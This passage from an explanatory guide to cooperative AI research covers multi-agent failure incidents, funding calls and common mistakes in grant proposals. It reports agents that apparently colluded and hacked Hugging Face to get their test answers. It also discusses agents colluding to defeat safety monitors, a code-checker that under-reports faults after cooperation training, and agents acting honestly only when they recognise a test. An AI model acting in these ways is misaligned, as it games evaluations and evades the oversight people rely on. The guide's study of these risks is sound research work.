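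Groups can also fail all at once. Say a developer runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of misbehaving on any given day. If they fail independently, about ten will misbehave each day, and a day with 100 failures is practically impossible. But if they are copies that all react the same way to the same misleading file, nothing will go wrong on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 will misbehave on the remaining day. Testing a single agent would give a failure rate of 1% in both cases. For this reason, Anderson argues that the AI monitoring a group should be a different model from the agents it monitors, ideally from a different model family.

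He also finds that developers rarely test AI systems in groups. In the system cards that companies publish with their models, he counts only Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of group abilities in Anthropic's card for Opus 5. Companies may run tests that they leave out of system cards. Anthropic, for example, published its experiment with rival copies separately. Even so, very little had changed in the 18 months after Hammond and colleagues complained, in February 2025, that developers test their systems in isolation.

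The incidents therefore strengthen the case for testing the same agents both alone and together, and for monitoring what a whole group does. They also strengthen the case for research on detecting unauthorised coordination, and on how training agents for teamwork changes their behaviour in other settings.

#### What three cases cannot show

We can't tell from three cases how common such failures are, because Anderson has no figure for the total number of agent teams. Three serious failures among 3,000 teams would be alarming, while three among 300 million would suggest that most teams are safe.

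He also chose prominent cases, and all three involved cyberattacks. A hacked company has a reason to investigate and computer records to check, but customers who pay slightly too much because sellers' agents have colluded may never find out. Choosing problems by counting headlines would therefore put too much weight on computer security and too little on pricing.

The cases also all involve agents that worked together when they shouldn't have, whereas the foundation is most concerned about agents with different objectives that fail to cooperate. Each incident involved copies of one company's models run by a single organisation. The incidents are good evidence that groups of agents need attention, but almost no evidence about negotiations or conflicts between agents that serve different people. Anderson himself warns against treating collusion as the only danger.

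The cause of the failures is even harder to identify. Anderson thinks contact with the group made OpenAI's agents behave worse, but he accepts that they would probably not have found one another's messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that refused fewer requests about hacking, so the agents might have behaved differently in ordinary use. To isolate the group's effect, researchers would have to run the same agents with and without contact.

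The experiments Anderson cites have mixed results. Shen and colleagues found that simulated organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model acting alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. Anthropic found that teams of agents discovered about as many software flaws as single agents for the same amount of AI processing, though Anderson expects teamwork to help more in real attacks. He also predicts that rogue groups will tend to develop more ambitious goals than their members. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit this prediction well, because they kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to their test.

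Anderson writes that researchers had anticipated all of this, and he quotes the warning by Hammond and colleagues that groups could develop dangerous capabilities or goals. However, their report describes 33 ways things could go wrong, so a few were likely to happen soon. A fair test of their foresight would also count the warnings that have not come true, and it is too early for that. The Hugging Face attack might be the missing example of emergent agency, because Anderson suggests that one could regard the whole group as an agent less aligned than its members.

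### Funding calls

A call for proposals shows which gaps a funder will pay to fill. It is a stronger signal than an opinion, since a funder that chooses badly wastes its own money, but it may rest on the same opinions. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners say that three papers inspired their 2026 call. One is the report by Hammond and colleagues. Another, *Distributional AGI Safety* from Google DeepMind, considers whether very capable AI might arise from networks of specialised agents. The third sets out the case for ARIA's Scaling Trust programme. All three come from partners in the call, so the call does not independently confirm their claims.

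The table compares the 2026 call with the foundation's own 2025 call and with the survey that Dafoe and colleagues wrote in 2020.

| | 2020 survey | 2025 call | 2026 joint call |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main priorities** | Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions | Evaluating agents' capabilities and propensities for cooperation, ahead of other areas | Testbeds, the science of agent networks, infrastructure, and oversight and control |
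| **Making agents better at cooperating** | A central aim | Wanted, if it does more to help than to harm | Only with a clear safety purpose and tests on whole groups |
| **AI that helps people cooperate** | Included | Included | Excluded |

These documents have different purposes. The 2020 survey offered no money, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote the 2025 call for its own grants, and the 2026 call had to suit five organisations. Some of the differences between them therefore reflect who wrote them rather than a change of mind.

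#### From single agents to populations

The clearest change is in what researchers have to measure. In 2025, a project testing how spiteful different models are fell within one of the foundation's two highest priorities. In 2026, the project would also have to show how spite affects a population, for instance by putting ten spiteful agents into a market of 200 and recording whether trade breaks down. The 2026 call still covers capabilities and propensities, but mainly as causes of what happens in a whole network.

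This change follows from the argument that safe agents need not form a safe group, and from what companies now deploy. Dafoe and colleagues wrote when there were few language-model agents, so they had to describe the abilities that future agents would need. Agents from different owners are now beginning to interact on shared digital infrastructure, so the funders of the 2026 call can ask for tests of those agents. The call lists testbeds first because such tests need them.

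#### From joint gains to safety

The main question in 2020 was how AI could help agents achieve more together, whereas in 2026 the funders ask how to keep people safe in a world with millions of interacting agents. Schmidt Sciences supports the call through its programmes on trustworthy AI and AI agents, which focus on the risks of the most advanced systems, so the partnership probably explains part of the change.

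The call's section on oversight covers much that the 2020 survey didn't emphasise. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners want ways to trace a failure back to the agent or instruction that caused it, and to spot collusion when an investigator can see only some of the messages. They also suggest limits on how quickly agents may act, which could stop a sudden fall in prices from triggering further falls. The call opened in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, so these priorities weren't a response to it.

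Some older topics continue under new names. Funders now place commitment under infrastructure, where they ask for work on conditional promises and ways to withdraw an agent's authority. Work on institutions continues as work on reputation systems and procedures for settling disputes between agents. A researcher who has spent years on commitment may still have a suitable project, but would need to explain how it makes real agents safer.

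#### Why AI for human cooperation dropped out

In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation gave tools for collective decisions as an example of the work it most wanted. A year later, the joint call excluded AI that helps people negotiate, mediate disputes or run democratic institutions. The partners give three possible reasons for their exclusions, without saying which applies to each topic: other channels are already pursuing it, it concerns individual agents, or it falls outside the call's technical focus on whole systems. For human cooperation, they note that the main goal is to help people work together rather than to make multi-agent AI safe, so the call's focus is the most likely reason.

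The funders may still think the excluded subject is important. They also exclude work on aligning individual agents, on which Google DeepMind has spent years. Research on the inequality that could arise if only some people have powerful agents is excluded too, although the funders acknowledge that it is related to multi-agent safety.

A researcher working on mediation tools should treat the exclusion as information about where to apply for funding. The exclusion may also make the subject more neglected. If enough researchers leave mediation to compete for the new grants, each remaining project will be less likely to duplicate other work, and a funder who still values the subject will have more reason to support it.

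## Common mistakes of newcomers

In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation had more money for research than good proposals to spend it on. It invited applications four times that year. Its December 2024 review, *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, reports that a large majority of the proposals were out of scope and that many of the rest did not match the foundation's priorities. The foundation funded three projects for a total of about £660,000 and asked for revisions to two more, worth another £170,000. This was less than half of what it had budgeted. One of the three funded teams had to revise its plan, and the other two had to accept conditions.

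The foundation blames its own communication, because it had deliberately described its scope as broadly as possible. But the applicants arguably chose badly too. The three grants averaged £220,000, which gave them good reason to find out what the funder was looking for.

An essay by Cecilia Tilli, a member of the foundation's staff, supports the foundation's explanation. *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner* (2024) lists six descriptions of the field that she collected while preparing for her job interview there. One covers only building machines with the abilities needed for cooperation, while another covers any AI research that gives insight into problems of cooperation. She eventually concluded that the field had no agreed definition. She also struggled at first to see how cooperative AI differed from alignment, and an applicant with the same difficulty could easily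 have submitted an alignment project. If a future staff member found the field this confusing, outsiders reading a deliberately broad call would have too.

Another possibility is that few people had a suitable project ready. The foundation had done little outreach for its grants. Tilli reports that 150 people applied for 16 places on its doctoral fellowship that year, so there was no shortage of interest. But a student who wants to enter the field may be years away from leading a £200,000 project.

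For 2025 the foundation listed specific research areas and required applicants to choose among them. By late July it had made at least four grants that year, compared with three in all of 2024. This is only weak evidence that a clearer scope helped, because the foundation had also introduced short pre-proposals, earlier feedback for the best applicants, and smaller grants for early-career researchers. A better test would be whether the share of out-of-scope proposals fell.

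Poor communication probably explains much but not all of the result, since a proposal without a clear method would be weak whatever the scope. In its 2025 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation says its guidelines cover most of the reasons it rejects proposals, so applicants can check for these problems before they apply. These reasons come from one funder, which doesn't say how often each one occurs.

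### No visible path to impact

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Proposal Writing Guidelines*, one of the most common failings of otherwise well-written proposals is that reviewers can't see why the project would matter to society. Specialists are prone to this mistake because their colleagues rarely ask them to explain why their work matters.

Suppose an auction theorist proposes to prove that prices settle in fewer rounds under a new bidding rule. She could point out that AI agents will soon do a lot of trading, but this would show only that auctions matter, not that her theorem does.

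It would be better for a newcomer to name someone who would act differently because of her result. For example, companies that auction computing time might adopt her proposed auction rule if they lose customers when agents' bids make prices swing. She can ask one of these companies before she applies. If it says it would never change its auction, she will have learned this in an afternoon rather than after two years of work.

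### A plan too vague to assess

Newcomers often write plans that are too vague. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it can't evaluate a project if the description is too general. A vague plan is tempting because nobody can find fault with it, it leaves the researcher free to change direction, and it saves space in a two-page pre-proposal for explaining why the subject matters.

Newcomers often describe their projects too vaguely for a reviewer to assess. For example, "We will study trust between AI agents and develop ways to improve it" could describe many different projects. A reviewer could assess this version: "Twenty buying agents and twenty selling agents will trade for 200 rounds, with and without a deposit that dishonest sellers lose. We will count the orders that buyers pay for and never receive."

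Writing the second version forces the applicant to notice problems. For example, the sellers might never cheat, and then the deposit would have nothing to prevent. A day of trial runs would reveal this. The Cooperative AI Foundation said in its review that it could be more tolerant of missing technical detail in the first stage. So the applicant can leave out how the agents store their memories, but she still needs to say what she will do and measure.

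### No comparison with earlier work

Work relevant to cooperative AI is scattered across economics, cryptography, political science and machine learning, often under different names. Newcomers can easily mistake an old idea for a new one because nobody in their department has heard of it. They may also avoid comparing their work closely with earlier work because that would show how small their contribution is.

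A newcomer may propose an experiment that has already been done. For example, a student might propose to test whether language models overfish a shared lake, but GovSim had tested 15 models on this by 2024. If the same fishers stayed at the lake throughout those tests, the student could instead study what happens when an agent that has taken too much can leave and return under another name. His proposal would then need only a short paragraph on what GovSim found, what it left open and how his experiment would answer that.

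The search for earlier work should include failed attempts. If three groups have tried a method and dropped it, reviewers will want to know what has changed.

### Several projects in one proposal

Applicants sometimes put several ideas into one proposal, hoping that a reviewer who dislikes one will like another. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that it tends to reject proposals whose parts are not closely connected, and it strongly recommends submitting separate ideas as separate proposals.

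Say an applicant has three unrelated ideas, and each has a 30% chance of being good enough to fund. If she submits them separately and reviewers judge each on its merits, there is a 66% chance that at least one will succeed. If she combines them in one proposal and reviewers require every part to be good enough, the chance is under 3%. Real reviewers may be less strict and offer to fund only the best part, but they would still have to find it among the others.

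This comparison assumes she can write three proposals as good as the combined one. If she has time for only one, she should choose her best idea and leave the others out.

Some projects need several parts. If an applicant builds a simulated market with known cartels and uses it to test a cartel detector, that is one project, because the test needs the market. A survey of public attitudes to AI and a theorem about bargaining would be two more projects, because the test needs neither.

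### Assuming that more cooperation is always good

Newcomers may treat any increase in cooperation as a success because the word sounds positive. When Tilli first read the field's list of abilities that cooperation requires, just after finishing a course on AI safety, she instead thought it sounded dangerous. She still thinks these abilities could be misused.

One mistake is to train AIs to cooperate better without checking whether this harms other people. Suppose a company has one AI write software and another check it for faults. A student trains the two to cooperate, and their output rises from 60 finished tasks a day to 80. But when he plants 20 faults in the code, the checker reports only 5, down from 16 before the training, so the software's users are worse off. Will Aldred raised a similar concern in a comment on Tilli's essay, saying that making AIs more cooperative in certain ways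 might help them collude to defeat a safety scheme that would otherwise have worked.

The student could avoid this mistake by measuring what happens to people outside the pair, and by including tasks in which an agent should refuse to go along with its partner. The definition of cooperative intelligence that Tilli found most useful is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of other agents. By this definition, the checker has become less cooperatively intelligent.

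Tilli argues that these dangerous abilities are being developed outside cooperative AI anyway, and that the field should study them and steer their development. This is a good reason to study abilities that companies already have, but not to publish new ones. If a researcher publishes an ability two years before companies would have developed it, swindlers can start using it two years earlier.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025), students at the summer school broadly agreed that AI systems should be "cautiously cooperative" rather than overly trusting, but disagreed about whether these systems will need explicit rules for when to cooperate.

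### Giving agents the reputation systems people use

The 2026 joint call excludes ready-made identity systems, including human reputation systems such as the customer ratings that persuade people to buy from strangers online. Rating AI agents in the same way may seem natural, but the Cooperative AI Foundation wants applicants to deal with the fact that people can copy agents, and that agents have no lasting biological identity and act at machine speed.

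An invented example shows why copying matters. A selling agent earns 10 a week with good ratings and 2 without them, and good ratings take five weeks to build. If the agent keeps a customer's payment of 30 without delivering anything, it has to start again under a new name and loses 8 a week for five weeks, or 40 in all, so it does better to stay honest.

Now suppose the agent's owner makes ten copies of it that buy from one another and leave positive reviews. A new name then earns good ratings in a week, so cheating costs only 8 and still brings in 30. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses this choice between keeping a reputation and abandoning it, and finds that reputation alone may not keep agents honest when a new identity is cheap enough.

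Manipulation of this kind already seems to happen. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents and recording their ratings on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that most of the registered identities were placeholders rather than working agents. It also reports widespread signs, on all three blockchains studied, that people were using many identities to influence ratings. Its recommendations include tying each rating to a transaction that others can verify, limiting how far any one rating can move the total, and making ratings more expensive to influence when more is at stake.

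A deposit would also help in the example. If a cheating agent lost a deposit of 25 as well as the 8 for rebuilding its reputation, it would lose 33 to gain 30. But an agent can take 100 orders before the first customer complains, and it would then gain 3,000 and lose only 33. A separate deposit of 25 on each order would raise its total loss to only 2,508. To make cheating unprofitable, the marketplace would have to require a deposit of almost 30 per order or limit how many orders an agent can hold at once.

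Some human institutions may still work with little change. If a marketplace verifies the legal owner of every agent and bans the owner when an agent cheats, the owner can't escape the ban by renaming the agent. *Tempting the Agent* notes that legal liability, exclusion and the cost of re-entry can penalize misconduct even when nobody can identify an agent perfectly. An applicant who wants to reuse a human system should therefore explain what makes it work for people and check that this still holds for agents.

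### Eight questions for one project

The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends that applicants consider a set of questions by George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA, an American defence research agency, from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions, which the agency uses to assess every research programme it proposes. The table paraphrases the questions and answers them for an invented project on deposits.

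| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Find out whether a deposit stops AI sellers from taking customers' money and disappearing. |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Buyers rely on ratings, which sellers can fake or escape by changing names. |
| What is new, and why should it work? | We will test current agents with tools and lasting memory, and let their owners copy and rename them. A cheat can change its name but can't recover its deposit. |
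| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | Marketplace operators have to decide what to require of sellers. With better rules, buyers would lose less money. |
| What are the risks? | The agents may behave honestly only because they recognise a test. Deposits may shut out honest sellers with little money. Our results may show swindlers the cheapest way to rebuild a reputation. |
| How much will it cost? | $240,000: $150,000 for a researcher, $50,000 for a part-time engineer, $30,000 for computing and $10,000 for travel and publication. |
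| How long will it take? | Eighteen months. |
| How will you check for success along the way and at the end? | After six months, agents must cheat clearly more often when new names are cheap. By the end, deposits must halve the losses with a model we did not use in designing them, and keep out fewer than one in ten honest newcomers. |

The computing budget follows from the design, so a reviewer can check it. Three costs of changing names, three sizes of deposit and two models make 18 combinations. Running each one 20 times takes 360 runs, which at $50 each would cost $18,000. The remaining $12,000 is for trial runs and mistakes. The total is below the $300,000 limit on the Cooperative AI Foundation's lower tier of joint grants.

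The last question especially helps beginners because it makes them decide in advance what would count as failure. If agents cheat no more often when new names are cheap, the team should stop and look for another problem. Without this check, they might keep adjusting the simulation until the agents cheat, then present the deposit as a success.

The list also has gaps for cooperative AI. A researcher could answer the question about risks by discussing only how the project might fail, and not the harm it might do if it succeeded. The list has no question about whether someone else would do the work anyway. A large marketplace loses customers when sellers cheat them, so it has good reason to test deposits itself. But it may not see what happens when a seller cheats on one marketplace and opens an account on another. Studying several marketplaces with separate records would make the project less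 likely to duplicate a company's work.

### A personal research agenda

A proposal covers one project, but a student also needs a way to choose the next one. The personal agenda that students draft in the Cooperative AI Foundation's course is based on *How to do Research that Matters*, a talk Hammond gave in 2024. It has three parts: how and why the research matters, how it fits in with other people's work, and how the student's own projects fit into it. The course allows an hour for this and accepts a rough draft. A student interested in reputation might write:

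1. **Why it matters:** "People are starting to let agents buy and sell for them. Marketplaces will soon choose rules for these agents, and rules that let cheats start afresh could cost many people money. I want operators to have tested alternatives before they choose."
2. **How it fits others' work:** "Economists have modelled when an agent would abandon its reputation, and others have found manipulated ratings in real registries. I can run experiments with language-model agents, which would connect the models to the records."
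3. **How my projects fit:** "I will first reproduce the effect of cheap names in a small market. Then I will test deposits, and after that I will ask an operator to try the best version."

The third part helps the student turn projects down. If a friend invites her to compare the personalities of ten language models, she can see that the project doesn't fit. She might still join for a month to learn how to run large experiments, but she would know that she was joining for the training.

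At the 2026 summer school, Hammond advised students to consider how future AI capabilities could change the importance of a problem, and whether their work could be misused or could backfire, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). The student could add a line to her agenda about what would change her mind. For example, if every marketplace began to verify agents' owners, new names would no longer be easy to get, and she should move to another problem. If agents became able to forge proof of ownership, her problem would become more important.

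Hammond also named promising areas, including tests of groups of agents, ways to detect and prevent collusion, and unequal access to powerful agents. The joint call excludes unequal access, even though the foundation where Hammond is research director helped write the call. A newcomer who treated it as a complete list of worthwhile problems would therefore miss one that he recommends.

The team that won the prize for the best student project proposed to study bargaining between two players who lack some information, and to ask whether changing what each player knows could help without leaving anyone worse off. The foundation praised the team for combining importance, neglectedness and tractability with a path to impact and an analysis of how the work could backfire. But a two-player game would probably be rejected as a toy system under the joint call.

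### Conflicting advice and overcorrection

Much of this advice also appears in guides for people entering AI alignment. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* warns against starting a project of three months or more without a clear idea of how it would help. For example, some people study machine learning without knowing which problem they hope to solve with it or when they will have learned enough. It also warns against taking over a senior researcher's agenda without understanding why it is useful. The first part of a personal agenda should prevent this second mistake.

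The guide tells newcomers that they needn't read everything before contributing ideas, and that some ideas come more easily to people who haven't absorbed everyone else's assumptions. But the Cooperative AI Foundation wants a comparison with previous work. A newcomer can follow both pieces of advice by writing down her own ideas first and searching the literature before she applies for funding.

People disagree more about training. The guide claims that people can get near the frontier of alignment research in about six months to a year, and that newcomers often spend too long on mathematics and degrees. One reader replied that many important contributors have doctorates, and that new ideas have often come from people with a broad and deep education. Neither the guide nor the reader offers data. The Cooperative AI Foundation said in its 2025 call that formal research training tended to strengthen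 a proposal but was not strictly required. Cooperative AI also draws on game theory, economics and law, so someone with a degree in one of them may have more to contribute than someone who has spent six months reading about alignment.

The guide adds that people can go too far in avoiding any of the traps it describes. Someone who insists on a complete account of a project's impact before starting may never start. A student who has learned that cooperation can do harm might refuse to work on anything that makes agents more cooperative, and so leave the beneficial uses to others. Another, told that plans should be concrete, might choose a small experiment on matrix games because it is easy to describe.

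Applicants can also read too much into a reviewer's comments. The Cooperative AI Foundation found that several applicants with promising ideas never resubmitted, despite being encouraged to. Others took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that the foundation was very unlikely to fund in any form. It now gives feedback to far fewer people and accepts a greater risk of rejecting good ideas early, so that it can spend more time improving the best proposals. An applicant who is rejected without comments therefore learns little about whether the problem is worth working on. She would learn more by showing a one-page outline to someone who might use the result.
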